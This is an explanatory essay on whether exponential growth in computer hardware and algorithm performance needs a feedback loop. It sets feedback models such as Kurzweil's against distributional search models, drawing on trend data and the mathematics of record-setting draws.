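# Explaining exponential growth in computing performance without feedback

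## The puzzle and what counts as feedback

Computer performance has grown roughly exponentially since the middle of the twentieth century, by about the same percentage every year. Part of the growth comes from hardware and part from algorithms, the procedures that computers carry out. People often explain the trend by a feedback loop, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's and each gain helps produce the next. A rival explanation involves no feedback loop. Possible designs and algorithms may differ in performance by enormous factors, and research may find better ones at a pace that depends little on how good computers already are.

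In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which almost nothing else useful has done. Algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two, even though the two fields hardly resemble each other. Huge companies with large internal research departments make the hardware, while algorithms come mostly from scattered individuals and small groups who borrow from one another and each work on their own kind of problem. One of Hanson's examples, from a White House advisory report, was a benchmark production-planning problem that computers came to solve 43 million times faster over 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

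He had also seen an early draft of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned it with the dispute over AI self-improvement in mind, which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The two rates match only loosely. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* estimates, with low confidence, that algorithms contribute 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Hardware also improves smoothly while algorithms tend to improve in large, infrequent steps, according to MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, so the rates match only as averages over decades.

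Hanson considered four possible common causes. First, hardware and algorithms are both digital, which lets engineers reason about them formally, but plenty of digital technologies improve much more slowly. Second, engineers in both fields use software, so better software might speed up both, though it gets little weight in accounts of either field. Third, new algorithms might make each generation of hardware possible, though he had not heard it explained that way. Fourth, better hardware might let researchers try more algorithms, which seemed to him to fit best. In all but the first, progress in computing depends on the computing that people already have.

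### Log scales

Quality, written $Q$, is the performance of a design or algorithm on some stated measure, such as operations per dollar or the inverse of running time. On a log scale, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A factor of ten, which is one unit on a base-10 log scale, is called an order of magnitude, so Hanson's million-fold fall in the cost of hardware is six orders of magnitude.

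If quality gains a constant fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years $Q(t) = Q_0(1+g)^t$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log Q(t) = \log Q_0 + t \log(1+g).$$

Only $t$ changes on the right-hand side, so the plot is a straight line with slope $\log(1+g)$. Growth of six orders of magnitude in forty years gives a slope of 0.15 a year. Since $10^{0.15}$ is 1.41, performance grows 41 percent a year, or doubles every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the same trend as "35 percent a year" for Moore's law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That figure is the slope in natural logarithms, $\ln 2 / 2 = 0.35$.

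Logs also turn products into sums, which makes it easy to divide the total gain between hardware and algorithms. In the production-planning example, hardware contributed 3.0 orders of magnitude and algorithms 4.6, or 0.20 and 0.31 a year. The contribution from algorithms was about 50% larger, which is still within Hanson's factor of two.

### The same curve with a loop and without one

The textbook equation for exponential growth is

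$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = kQ,$$

and it looks like a description of feedback, since the better computers are, the faster they improve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil derives it in just this way in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He takes computing power per unit of cost, $V$, to be proportional to $W$, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and he takes $W$ to grow at a rate proportional to $V$. Substitute one into the other and both grow exponentially.

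The roboticist Hans Moravec had already reached the same curve without a feedback loop. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposes that a constant number of people, working without help from computers, add to knowledge $W$ at a steady pace, so that $dW/dt = 1$. Each addition multiplies performance $V$, so $V = e^W$. Then $W = t$ and $V = e^t$, an ordinary Moore's law. Moravec had in mind independent innovations that multiply each other's effects. A sorting method might halve the computation a job needs, a new chip organization might double the computation from the same number of gates, and a circuit advance might double the gates in a given space.

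Dividing the textbook equation by $Q$ shows why the curve cannot decide between the two stories:

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = k.$$

This means that $\ln Q$ rises by a fixed amount each year. The original equation has $Q on the right because its left-hand side measures gains in absolute units, and a one percent gain is larger in those units for a fast computer than for a slow one. Anything that adds a constant amount to $\ln Q$ each year satisfies the equation.

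If anything, a steady exponential is slightly awkward evidence for a feedback loop, because a loop produces one only under an exact condition. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI progress. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which the absolute rate of improvement rises when quality rises by one percent and outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay fixed. Growth fizzles out if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, accelerates if it is above 1, and is exponential only if it is exactly 1, which they call a knife-edge. In Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the same condition is that each doubling of cumulative inputs doubles the output exactly once.

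With $dQ/dt = cQ^{\varepsilon}$, the percentage growth rate is proportional to $Q^{\varepsilon - 1}$, so growth is exponential only if $\varepsilon = 1$. Over Hanson's six orders of magnitude, $\varepsilon = 1.1$ would make the growth rate rise about fourfold, and $\varepsilon = 0.9$ would cut it to a quarter. For the rate to stay within a factor of two of where it started, $\varepsilon$ has to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Moravec ran into the same difficulty. When he kept $V = e^W$ but let computers do the research, performance became infinite at a finite date. He got a plain exponential from the loop only when performance grew in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil assumes this proportionality, though he grants that innovations generally multiply performance.

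There are two objections to this argument. First, Kurzweil thought the line bent upward, as it would with a strong loop. He put the doubling time at three years early in the twentieth century, two years mid-century and one year by 2005. Second, research effort has not stayed fixed, so a weak loop combined with growing effort could also produce a nearly straight line.

### Four mechanisms behind one word

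Part of the confusion is that people use "feedback" for several different things. It helps to split the yearly gain into two factors,

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = p \times E,$$

where $E$ is research effort, the people, money and experiments that go into the search each year, and $p$ is the gain in $\ln Q$ per unit of effort.

Better computers can speed up research directly, which raises $p$. In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil says that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, whereas today designers set some high-level parameters and software works out twelve levels of intermediate design. This is feedback in the strict sense because the current quality of computers affects how fast they improve, through the machines that researchers use.

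This channel certainly exists, but its strength is uncertain. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers a decade older or newer than their current ones. He guesses that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to something like nineteen or seventeen, respectively. At an eighteen-month doubling time, performance grows about a hundredfold in a decade, so a hundredfold change in the tools would alter the pace by about 6 percent. This is only a guess, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't work at Intel. It also covers only a ten-year gap. Freezing the engineers' tools for fifty years might have stopped progress altogether, even if freezing them for ten would barely have slowed it, because nobody could lay out a modern processor with pencil and paper.

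Better computers also raise $E$ through sales. People buy more computers when they are cheaper and faster, and the revenue pays for more research. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, lists this loop separately from the one through better methods. It is somewhat plausible in chipmaking, where the cost of a new factory has doubled about every four years and only a growing market can pay for that. This is feedback in a wider sense, because quality affects the speed of improvement only through money, and the same money from a government or an unrelated business would buy the same research.

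New designs also build on old ones. The programmer Linas Vepstas, in *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?*, describes a chip as the product of many small advances, such as purer silicon, deeper etching, more even doping, better machines for printing the pattern, and better motors and screws inside those machines. Each advance adds a few percent, but the gains multiply. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) derives exponential improvement from a related process, in which inventors make new designs by combining ideas that already work.

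None of this is feedback in either the strict or the wide sense. Engineers use the old design as a starting point, not as a tool, and the process would work the same way if they did every calculation by hand. Vepstas draws a comparison with particle accelerators, whose energy he reports has doubled about every two years since around 1950, even though no accelerator designs its successor. Economists often call building on an earlier design a loop (Cunningham and colleagues have a "self-feedback" term for it), but by that definition nearly every technology has feedback, so the word no longer distinguishes computers from other technologies.

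Finally, research effort can grow for outside reasons, such as universities training more engineers, governments funding laboratories, or the economy growing. This raises $E$, but it isn't feedback either, because better computers didn't cause the rise. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided it by the wages of skilled workers, and found that effort had grown 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Other ways of counting effort across the industry gave increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year throughout.

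This is also a problem for Moravec's loop-free model, because if $p$ were constant, 18 times the effort should have produced 18 times the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues conclude that each further step has become harder to find. The 2016 design-theory paper instead lists as an empirical regularity that the level of effort has little effect on the rate of progress. Flat growth is consistent with both readings, which disagree about what would have happened if effort had stayed at its 1971 level. I find it hard to believe the strong version of the design-theory reading, which implies that the industry could have saved nearly all of the money.

 

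### The distributional explanation

A distributional model explains the trend by the probability distribution of quality across all the designs that researchers could try. Each attempt is a random draw from this distribution, and researchers keep a draw if it is a record, meaning that it beats every earlier one. If the distribution covers many orders of magnitude, a record will often beat the previous best by a multiple, so the logarithm of the best design's quality rises. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) describes a model of this kind by the economist John Muth, in which innovators propose new designs at random.

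Here is a toy example with invented numbers, in which a laboratory tries one design a year for ten years.

| Year | Quality of the design tried | Best so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 6 | 500 | 500 |
| 7 | 16 | 500 |
| 8 | 100 | 500 |
| 9 | 8 | 500 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The best design improves 1,200-fold in nine years, an average factor of 2.2 a year, and the four records lie fairly close to a straight line on a log plot. Nobody used the computer of year 6 to find the design of year 10. The laboratory worked at the same pace throughout, and the ten designs could have turned up in any order.

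The gaps between records do get longer, though, from two years to three and then four. This is normal for independent draws at a constant rate, because the $n$th draw has only one chance in $n$ of beating all the earlier ones. Muth's own result was a power law, in which each further doubling of quality takes a constant multiple of the attempts made so far. On a plot of log quality against time, that curve flattens. To get a true exponential, a modeler has to add something, such as draws that become more frequent each year or that start from the current best design.

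The explanation for Hanson's puzzle would then be that hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates because their spreads, and the ways people search them, are similar enough. That leaves another coincidence to explain, which is why two such different fields should have comparable spreads. The explanation is consistent with the difference in rhythm that MIT reports, because many small steps and a few large ones can add up to the same overall rate of improvement.

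Any model of this kind rests on four assumptions:

- The measure. There has to be one number that most improvements raise. Vepstas observes that chip engineers long aimed everything at speed, whereas gains in cars went into quietness, comfort, safety and fuel economy, so no single figure rose dramatically.
- The spread. It has to be wide on the log scale, and its tail, the upper end, determines how rare much better designs are. This is hard to check, because the designs that nobody has tried leave no data.
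- The search process. The modeler has to state how many draws researchers make each year and whether each is independent or modifies the current best. The claim that there is no feedback belongs here: neither the number of draws nor their chance of success may depend on how good computers already are.
- The ceiling. The highest quality that physics or mathematics allows has to lie far above the present best. A program that must read every item in a list cannot take fewer steps than there are items, and once an algorithm is close to that bound, no amount of search will find another factor of a thousand.

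## Measure the hardware trend and check that it is exponential

A distributional model explains growth in quality, so a modeler has to decide what quality means before asking whether it grows exponentially. Five measures of hardware are in common use:

- Transistors per chip are easy to count, but a manufacturer can raise the number by making a larger chip.
- Operations per second are closer to what users want. The figure is usually the peak speed on the specification sheet, and it depends on the number format, because a chip can do more operations on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones.
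- Operations per dollar are that speed divided by the price.
- Operations per joule are that speed divided by the power the chip draws.
- Total computing capacity sold is the speed of each chip times the number of chips sold.

Operations per dollar is the best measure for a model of design quality because buying a second chip doesn't raise it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak 32-bit speed and the purchase price, so it leaves out electricity, cooling, and the extra speed of the lower-precision formats common in AI. One series from the research group Epoch AI adds the cost of the server around the chip. A chip's price also includes the seller's profit, so a price war can raise operations per dollar without any change in design.

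Peak speed can also understate what buyers gain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that the world's raw AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

### Total capacity mixes better chips with more money

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If capacity measured design quality, 2023 would have been an astonishing year for engineering. But capacity is spending times performance per dollar, so on a log scale

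$$\log(\text{capacity}) = \log(\text{spending}) + \log(\text{performance per dollar}).$$

According to quarterly data from Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, from about \$3.8 billion to \$60 billion a quarter. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Capacity therefore rose about 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, of which spending contributed 1.2 and performance per dollar 0.4. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, so spending accounts for nearly all of the growth in 2023.

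The largest machines show a similar mixture. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 30 percent a year.

Even performance per dollar can mislead if it is averaged over purchases. By Epoch AI's figures, the average roughly doubled during 2025 as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, but the best value on the list did not improve. That was Google's TPU v6e, which had been on the list since the third quarter of 2024 and gave about two and a half times the late-2025 average. Part of the TPU's lead comes from accounting, because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay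 Nvidia's margin.

### Moore's law and the main series

Moore's law is the best-known hardware trend, but people use the name for several claims. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how they changed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling every two years. By 1979 he was calling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell one to three orders of magnitude below it.

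Moore never proposed the popular 18-month figure, which he attributed to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Other writers then applied it to processing power, whole computers and the price of computing. The choice of doubling time matters because over forty years, total growth differs by about eight orders of magnitude between a one-year and a three-year doubling time.

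Other series measure cost or speed directly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give yearly rates of decline in the cost of transistors, computer memory and hard disks. Epoch AI covers 470 graphics chips, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, tracks 16-bit speed per chip. The table converts falling costs into rising quality per dollar.

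| Measure | Data | Growth a year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Intel processor | 1971–2000 | 40% | 2.0 years | Tuomi |
| Transistors per dollar | 38 years | 65% | 1.4 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Memory per dollar | 37 years | 57% | 1.5 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Hard-disk storage per dollar | 20 years | 79% | 1.2 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| Operations per second per dollar, graphics chips | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years | Epoch AI |
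| Operations per second per AI chip | 16-bit peak speed | 36% | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| Operations per joule, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips bought | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

Every rate is an average, and some of the series have changed pace. Tuomi reports that a price index for memory chips fell about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s, 37 percent in the early 1980s and 19 percent from 1986 to 1996. Desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, instead fell faster over time, by 18 percent a year until 1989, then 34 percent, and then 41 percent in the late 1990s. Whether a modeler would have seen a slowdown or an acceleration therefore depends on which product they measured.

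The newer series in the table mostly grow more slowly than the older cost series. Some of the difference may be a real slowdown, but part of it comes from measuring different things, such as graphics chips instead of transistors. The 49 percent figure for recent AI chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent because the data cover only twelve quarters and most of the gain came in one burst.

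### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi concluded in 2002 that Moore's law had never been valid. When he plotted every Intel processor instead of a chosen few, transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Some jumps in the count came from changes in what was on the chip. In 1998 Intel's Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months because Intel had moved memory onto it.

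He also showed how much the choice of dates can change the plot. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but going by the number shipped, it might belong in 1983. Being able to move points by seven years makes it easy to get a straight line.

Tuomi's case on prices is weaker than it looks. Studies available around 1990 found that quality-adjusted computer prices were falling 20 to 30 percent a year, which he converts to a halving every 45 to 32 months. But those are the doubling times for growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. Prices falling at that rate halve every 37 to 23 months, which is still slower than every 18 months, but by much less.

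Kurzweil replied in 2003. He defended exponential growth mainly with the cost of computing over many decades, across a series of technologies that began before the chip, and relied much less on transistor counts for one company's processors. Tuomi is still right about the 18-month figure, but his own numbers fit a long exponential fairly well. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling every 24 or 25 months. The irregularities he found are real but small next to a rise of more than four orders of magnitude. A distributional model predicts some irregularity anyway, because records arrive at random.

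### Evidence that the line bends upward

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) poses a more serious challenge. It uses six series compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee: storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each in absolute terms (per unit of volume for storage) and per unit of cost. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century, and the calculation data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The analysis includes only the points that no earlier machine had matched.

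They then fitted a curve that contains the exponential as a special case:

$$Q(t) = \bigl(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the level, $\beta$ the speed and $\lambda$ the shape. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the curve approaches the ordinary exponential $e^{\alpha + \beta t}$. If $\lambda$ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If $\lambda$ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by $|\lambda| \ln 2$ years each year, and quality becomes infinite at a finite date. The team also allowed errors in neighboring years to be correlated, because treating them as independent would have overstated the evidence.

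The estimate of $\lambda$ was negative in all six series, by a statistically significant amount. This bears directly on feedback. Differentiating the curve gives

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = \beta Q^{-\lambda},$$

which is the earlier feedback equation $dQ/dt = cQ^{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon = 1 - \lambda$. A negative $\lambda$ is therefore what a feedback loop slightly stronger than the knife-edge would produce. The excess over 1 can be tiny. If doubling times fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, as Kurzweil believed, $\lambda$ would be about $-0.03$ and $\varepsilon$ about 1.03.

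However, other curves fit about as well. Nagy and colleagues tried two exponentials joined at a break, and also Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. They scored the fits with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The joined exponentials beat the double exponential in five of the six series, but the margins were too small to choose between them. The economist William Nordhaus had already found a break in computing speed around the Second World War. A single break is easy to explain without feedback, since a switch from gears to electronics gives engineers a new and wider range of designs to search. Growing research effort would also raise the growth rate.

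An appendix to the same paper derives the smooth curve without feedback. It assumes that an innovation needs many components, each ready at a random date, and arrives when the last one is ready. The latest of many random dates usually follows one of three standard distributions from extreme-value statistics. If the unit cost of the technology equals $-\ln F(t)$, where $F(t)$ is the probability that the innovation has arrived by time $t$, these distributions give growth that is faster than exponential, exponential, or slower than exponential.

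The cost formula is the weak step. It is derived from the assumption that the costs of independent technologies add when their probabilities multiply, and it isn't clear why the price of computing should follow that rule. The model also differs from the distributional one because it treats the dates as random, rather than the quality of designs.

The straight line may be good enough for periods of up to about fifty years. Farmer and Lafond interpret the long-run studies as a sign that Moore's law is an approximation for spans of roughly that length.

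### A random walk with drift

Even a correct straight line leaves open how far the future can stray from it. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Each year the log cost changes by a fixed drift $\mu$, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. This is a random walk, so the effect of a bad year persists and the next forecast starts from the new log cost. In an ordinary regression on time, the forecast would instead return to the old trend line.

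So errors build up. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from accumulated shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With five yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the two terms are 10 and 20, so most of the forecast error comes from misestimating the drift.

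To test this, they went through the past dates in turn, fitting the model to the five most recent cost changes and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The model matched them once it was changed so that good years tended to follow good years, with a correlation parameter of 0.63. The 53 technologies came from an initial set of 66, after they dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to drop, so the method may look more accurate in this test than it would have been in use.

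For transistors, the drift is $-0.50$ and $K$ is 0.24, which implies large uncertainty. With all 38 years of data and the correlated version of the model, the central forecast is that costs will fall about 150-fold over the next ten years, with a 95 percent range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. If transistor costs halved only every 2.5 years for a decade, compared with every 1.4 years before, the total fall would still be close to the edge of that range, so it takes a long slowdown to show that the underlying trend has changed.

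Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier progress, and they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. Search is one possible explanation. If progress comes from a few random jumps a year, and technologies differ mainly in jump size, larger jumps raise both the average gain and the noise. The pattern fits a distributional model, but many other processes would also produce it.

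The random walk describes a trend but doesn't explain it. Solar panels and transistors follow the same equation with drifts of $-0.10$ and $-0.50$, and the equation doesn't explain why one drift is five times the other.

Comparing forecast accuracy doesn't easily reveal the cause either. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production rises, are only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time alone. The two forecasts usually miss in the same direction by similar amounts. When cumulative production grows exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so learning from production and progress at a fixed yearly rate produce the same curve.

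### A procedure for measuring the trend

1. Fix the measure before drawing the curve. Write down the number format, what the price includes, the adjustment for inflation and the rule for dating a design, such as first sale or volume production. Use the same rules for every year.
2. Plot the best available design at each date on a log scale, and don't substitute the average purchase or the total sold. Keep the data on lesser designs as well, because they help in estimating the spread.
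3. Fit rivals to the straight line. These should include a line with one break, a curve that bends upward and one that flattens, since independent draws at a constant rate produce flattening. Allow for correlated errors, and test each curve on later years that played no part in the fit.
4. Report the uncertainty in the slope and in any forecast, with shocks that accumulate. If several curves fit about equally well, report all of them.

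## Calculate what random search at a constant rate produces

If a laboratory draws independently from a fixed distribution at a constant rate, its best result improves without feedback, but progress flattens on a log plot. For any plausible distribution, it flattens far too much to match forty years of computer hardware. Calculating the mismatch shows how much any additional assumption has to explain.

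### The best of N draws

Let $S(q)$ be the chance that a single draw has quality above $q$. The chance that all $N$ draws fall short of $q$ is

$$(1 - S(q))^N \approx e^{-N S(q)}.$$

If $q$ is the quality that one draw in $N$ exceeds, then $S(q) = 1/N$ and the exponent is $-1$. The best of the $N$ draws then falls short of $q$ 37 percent of the time and beats it 63 percent of the time. So the typical best, $Q_N$, is roughly the quality for which

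$$S(Q_N) = \frac{1}{N}.$$

Vinci and Lidar (2016) reach the same rule in *Optimally Stopped Optimization*. They study programs that search for good solutions partly at random, so a user runs the program many times and keeps the best answer. If each run reaches a target with probability $p$, the first success comes on run $n$ with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and it takes $1/p$ runs on average. A 99 percent chance of at least one success requires about $4.6/p$ runs.

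A design that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as many draws to find. How much better it performs depends on how widely performance varies among designs.

### Three spreads

**Lognormal.** This is a natural guess if a design's quality is the product of many independent factors. The log of quality is then a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a bell curve. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations above the median on the log scale. Far out in the tail, the chance of exceeding $z$ is about $e^{-z^2/2}/(z\sqrt{2\pi})$. Ignoring the denominator and setting the rest equal to $1/N$ gives $z = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so

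$$\ln Q_N \approx \ln Q_{\text{median}} + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log quality. The formula has the right shape but overshoots. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.7 standard deviations, whereas the exact value from a table of the normal distribution is 3.1.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is one order of magnitude and the laboratory makes 1,000 draws a year. With the exact values, the typical best design is 3.1 orders of magnitude above the median after one year, 3.7 after ten years and 4.3 after a hundred. The laboratory typically finds a design more than a thousand times better than the median in the first year, then improves on it only 15-fold in the next 99 years. Luck makes about as much difference as those 99 years, since the best design after one year has a 90 percent probability of lying between 2.7 and 3.9 orders above the median, a 14-fold range.

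A wider spread doesn't fix this. To gain the six orders of magnitude that hardware gained in Hanson's forty years, the laboratory would need a $\sigma$ of about 6.2 orders, which means one design in six would be over a million times better than the median. Growth would still slow over time. Quality would rise 17-fold in the second year and 9 percent in the fortieth, and half of the six orders would come within the first five years. A steady trend with the same total gain would give 41 percent every year.

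**Pareto tail.** Here the chance of exceeding $q$ is $q^{-\alpha}$, with quality measured in multiples of the worst design. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $Q_N = N^{1/\alpha}$, or

$$\ln Q_N = \frac{\ln N}{\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the tail is heavy, so much better designs are not much rarer. Each tenfold increase in draws now multiplies quality by the same factor, so quality grows faster than it does with the lognormal. But at a constant rate $N$ is proportional to time $t$, so quality grows as $t^{1/\alpha}$, a power law that isn't exponential for any $\alpha$, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to $1/t$. The economist Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that search models need a Pareto tail for steady growth (cited in Jones, 2004, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*), but in his model the number of draws also grows exponentially.

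**A uniform distribution on the log scale up to a ceiling** is a common guess for someone who knows only the lowest and highest possible quality. Every order of magnitude between them contains the same share of designs. If the range is $L$ orders wide, a draw has an $x/L$ chance of landing within $x$ orders of the ceiling, so the best of $N$ draws is typically $L/N$ orders below it. With a range of ten orders, ten draws typically get within about one order of the ceiling and 1,000 draws get within 2.3 percent, so the laboratory has almost nothing left to find after the first year.

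The table compares the three distributions at 1,000 draws a year. It gives performance in orders of magnitude above the median design for the lognormal and above the worst design for the other two.

| Spread | Best after 1, 10 and 100 years | Growth in the year after each |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, $\sigma$ of one order | 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 | 59%, 6%, 0.5% |
| Pareto tail, $\alpha = 1$ | 3, 4, 5 | 100%, 10%, 1% |
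| Uniform on the log scale, ten orders wide | 9.99, 9.999, 9.9999 | 1.2%, 0.02%, 0.0002% |

At a constant rate of draws, none of these distributions gives lasting exponential growth. It is also doubtful that anyone would keep searching at a constant rate. In Vinci and Lidar's problem, each run costs something, and the best policy is to stop once the expected gain from another run is worth less than the run costs. A company whose designs follow the lognormal distribution would pay for a thousand designs every year and get a 59 percent improvement at first, but only half a percent a century later. It would probably cut the budget unless its market had grown enormously.

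### Muth's and Roberts's models of cost

Muth's search model is the Pareto case expressed in costs, which can be easier to think about because they cannot fall below zero. In the version that *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* solves, a producer starts with a cost of 1 and tries one new method at each step. The new method's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the producer adopts the method if it is cheaper than the current one.

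If the current cost is $c$, the new method is cheaper with probability $c$. When it is cheaper, its cost is on average $c/2$, which saves $c/2$. The expected saving per attempt is the product of the two, so

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -\frac{c}{2} \times c = -\frac{1}{2}c^2.$$

To solve this, note that $1/c$ rises at a constant rate of one half. Starting from $c = 1$, the solution is $c = 2/(2+t)$. The exact average cost after $t$ attempts is

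$$c(t) = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

Both results fall as $1/t$, but the short derivation gives about twice the correct cost because it replaces the average of $c^2$ with the square of the average of $c$. After many attempts, the average of $c^2$ is about twice that square.

Each success halves the cost on average, so cost falls exponentially with the number of successes. But halving the cost also halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so each success takes about twice as long as the one before. Because cost falls exponentially with each success while the time between successes grows exponentially, cost follows a power law in the number of attempts. If quality is $1/c$, it grows linearly, by the same absolute amount with each attempt.

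More generally, if the chance of finding a cost below $c$ is proportional to $c^{\gamma}$ when $c$ is small, cost falls as $t^{-1/\gamma}$. A larger $\gamma$ means that cheap methods are rarer. With $\gamma = 3$, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21 percent, close to the 20 percent per doubling of cumulative output that is typical under Wright's law. This is slow, since forty times as many attempts cut the cost by a factor of 3.4, and a million-fold fall takes $10^{18}$ times as many.

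Muth also allowed for a cost floor. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, give his general formula for the expected cost after $n$ trials:

$$E[X_n] = x_0 + \Gamma\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\right)(An)^{-1/k}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the lowest possible cost, $k$ corresponds to $\gamma$, and $A$ measures how common nearly optimal methods are. The gamma function $\Gamma$ contributes only a constant, which is 1 for $k = 1$ and 0.89 for $k = 3$. The power law now applies only to the part of the cost above $x_0$. Once $x_0$ makes up most of the remaining cost, the curve flattens even on a log-log plot.

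Roberts proposed a lognormal version, which Yin and colleagues also summarize. The log of a method's efficiency follows a bell curve, and the worker switches to a new method only if it beats the current one by at least a fixed margin $a$, measured in standard deviations. This is more realistic than Muth's rule, since few factories would retool for a gain of a tenth of a percent. According to their summary, the result is again a power law in the number of trials $N$, whose exponent shrinks as $a$ grows.

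That can only be an approximation over a limited range. The method in use is never worse than the best one the worker has tried by more than $a$, because otherwise the worker would have switched. So in the long run log efficiency has to follow the logarithm of the best of $N$ lognormal draws, which rises as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, and efficiency therefore grows more slowly than any power law. The two are easy to confuse in data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws adds 0.63 standard deviations to the logarithm of the best draw, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 0.55, a difference that noise could easily hide.

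### Waiting times between records

There is another way to see the problem, and it doesn't require knowing the spread at all. Since the $n$th draw has one chance in $n$ of being a record, the expected number of records in $N$ draws is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58.$$

A laboratory that makes 1,000 draws a year should expect 7.5 records in its first year and only 4.6 more in the following 99 years.

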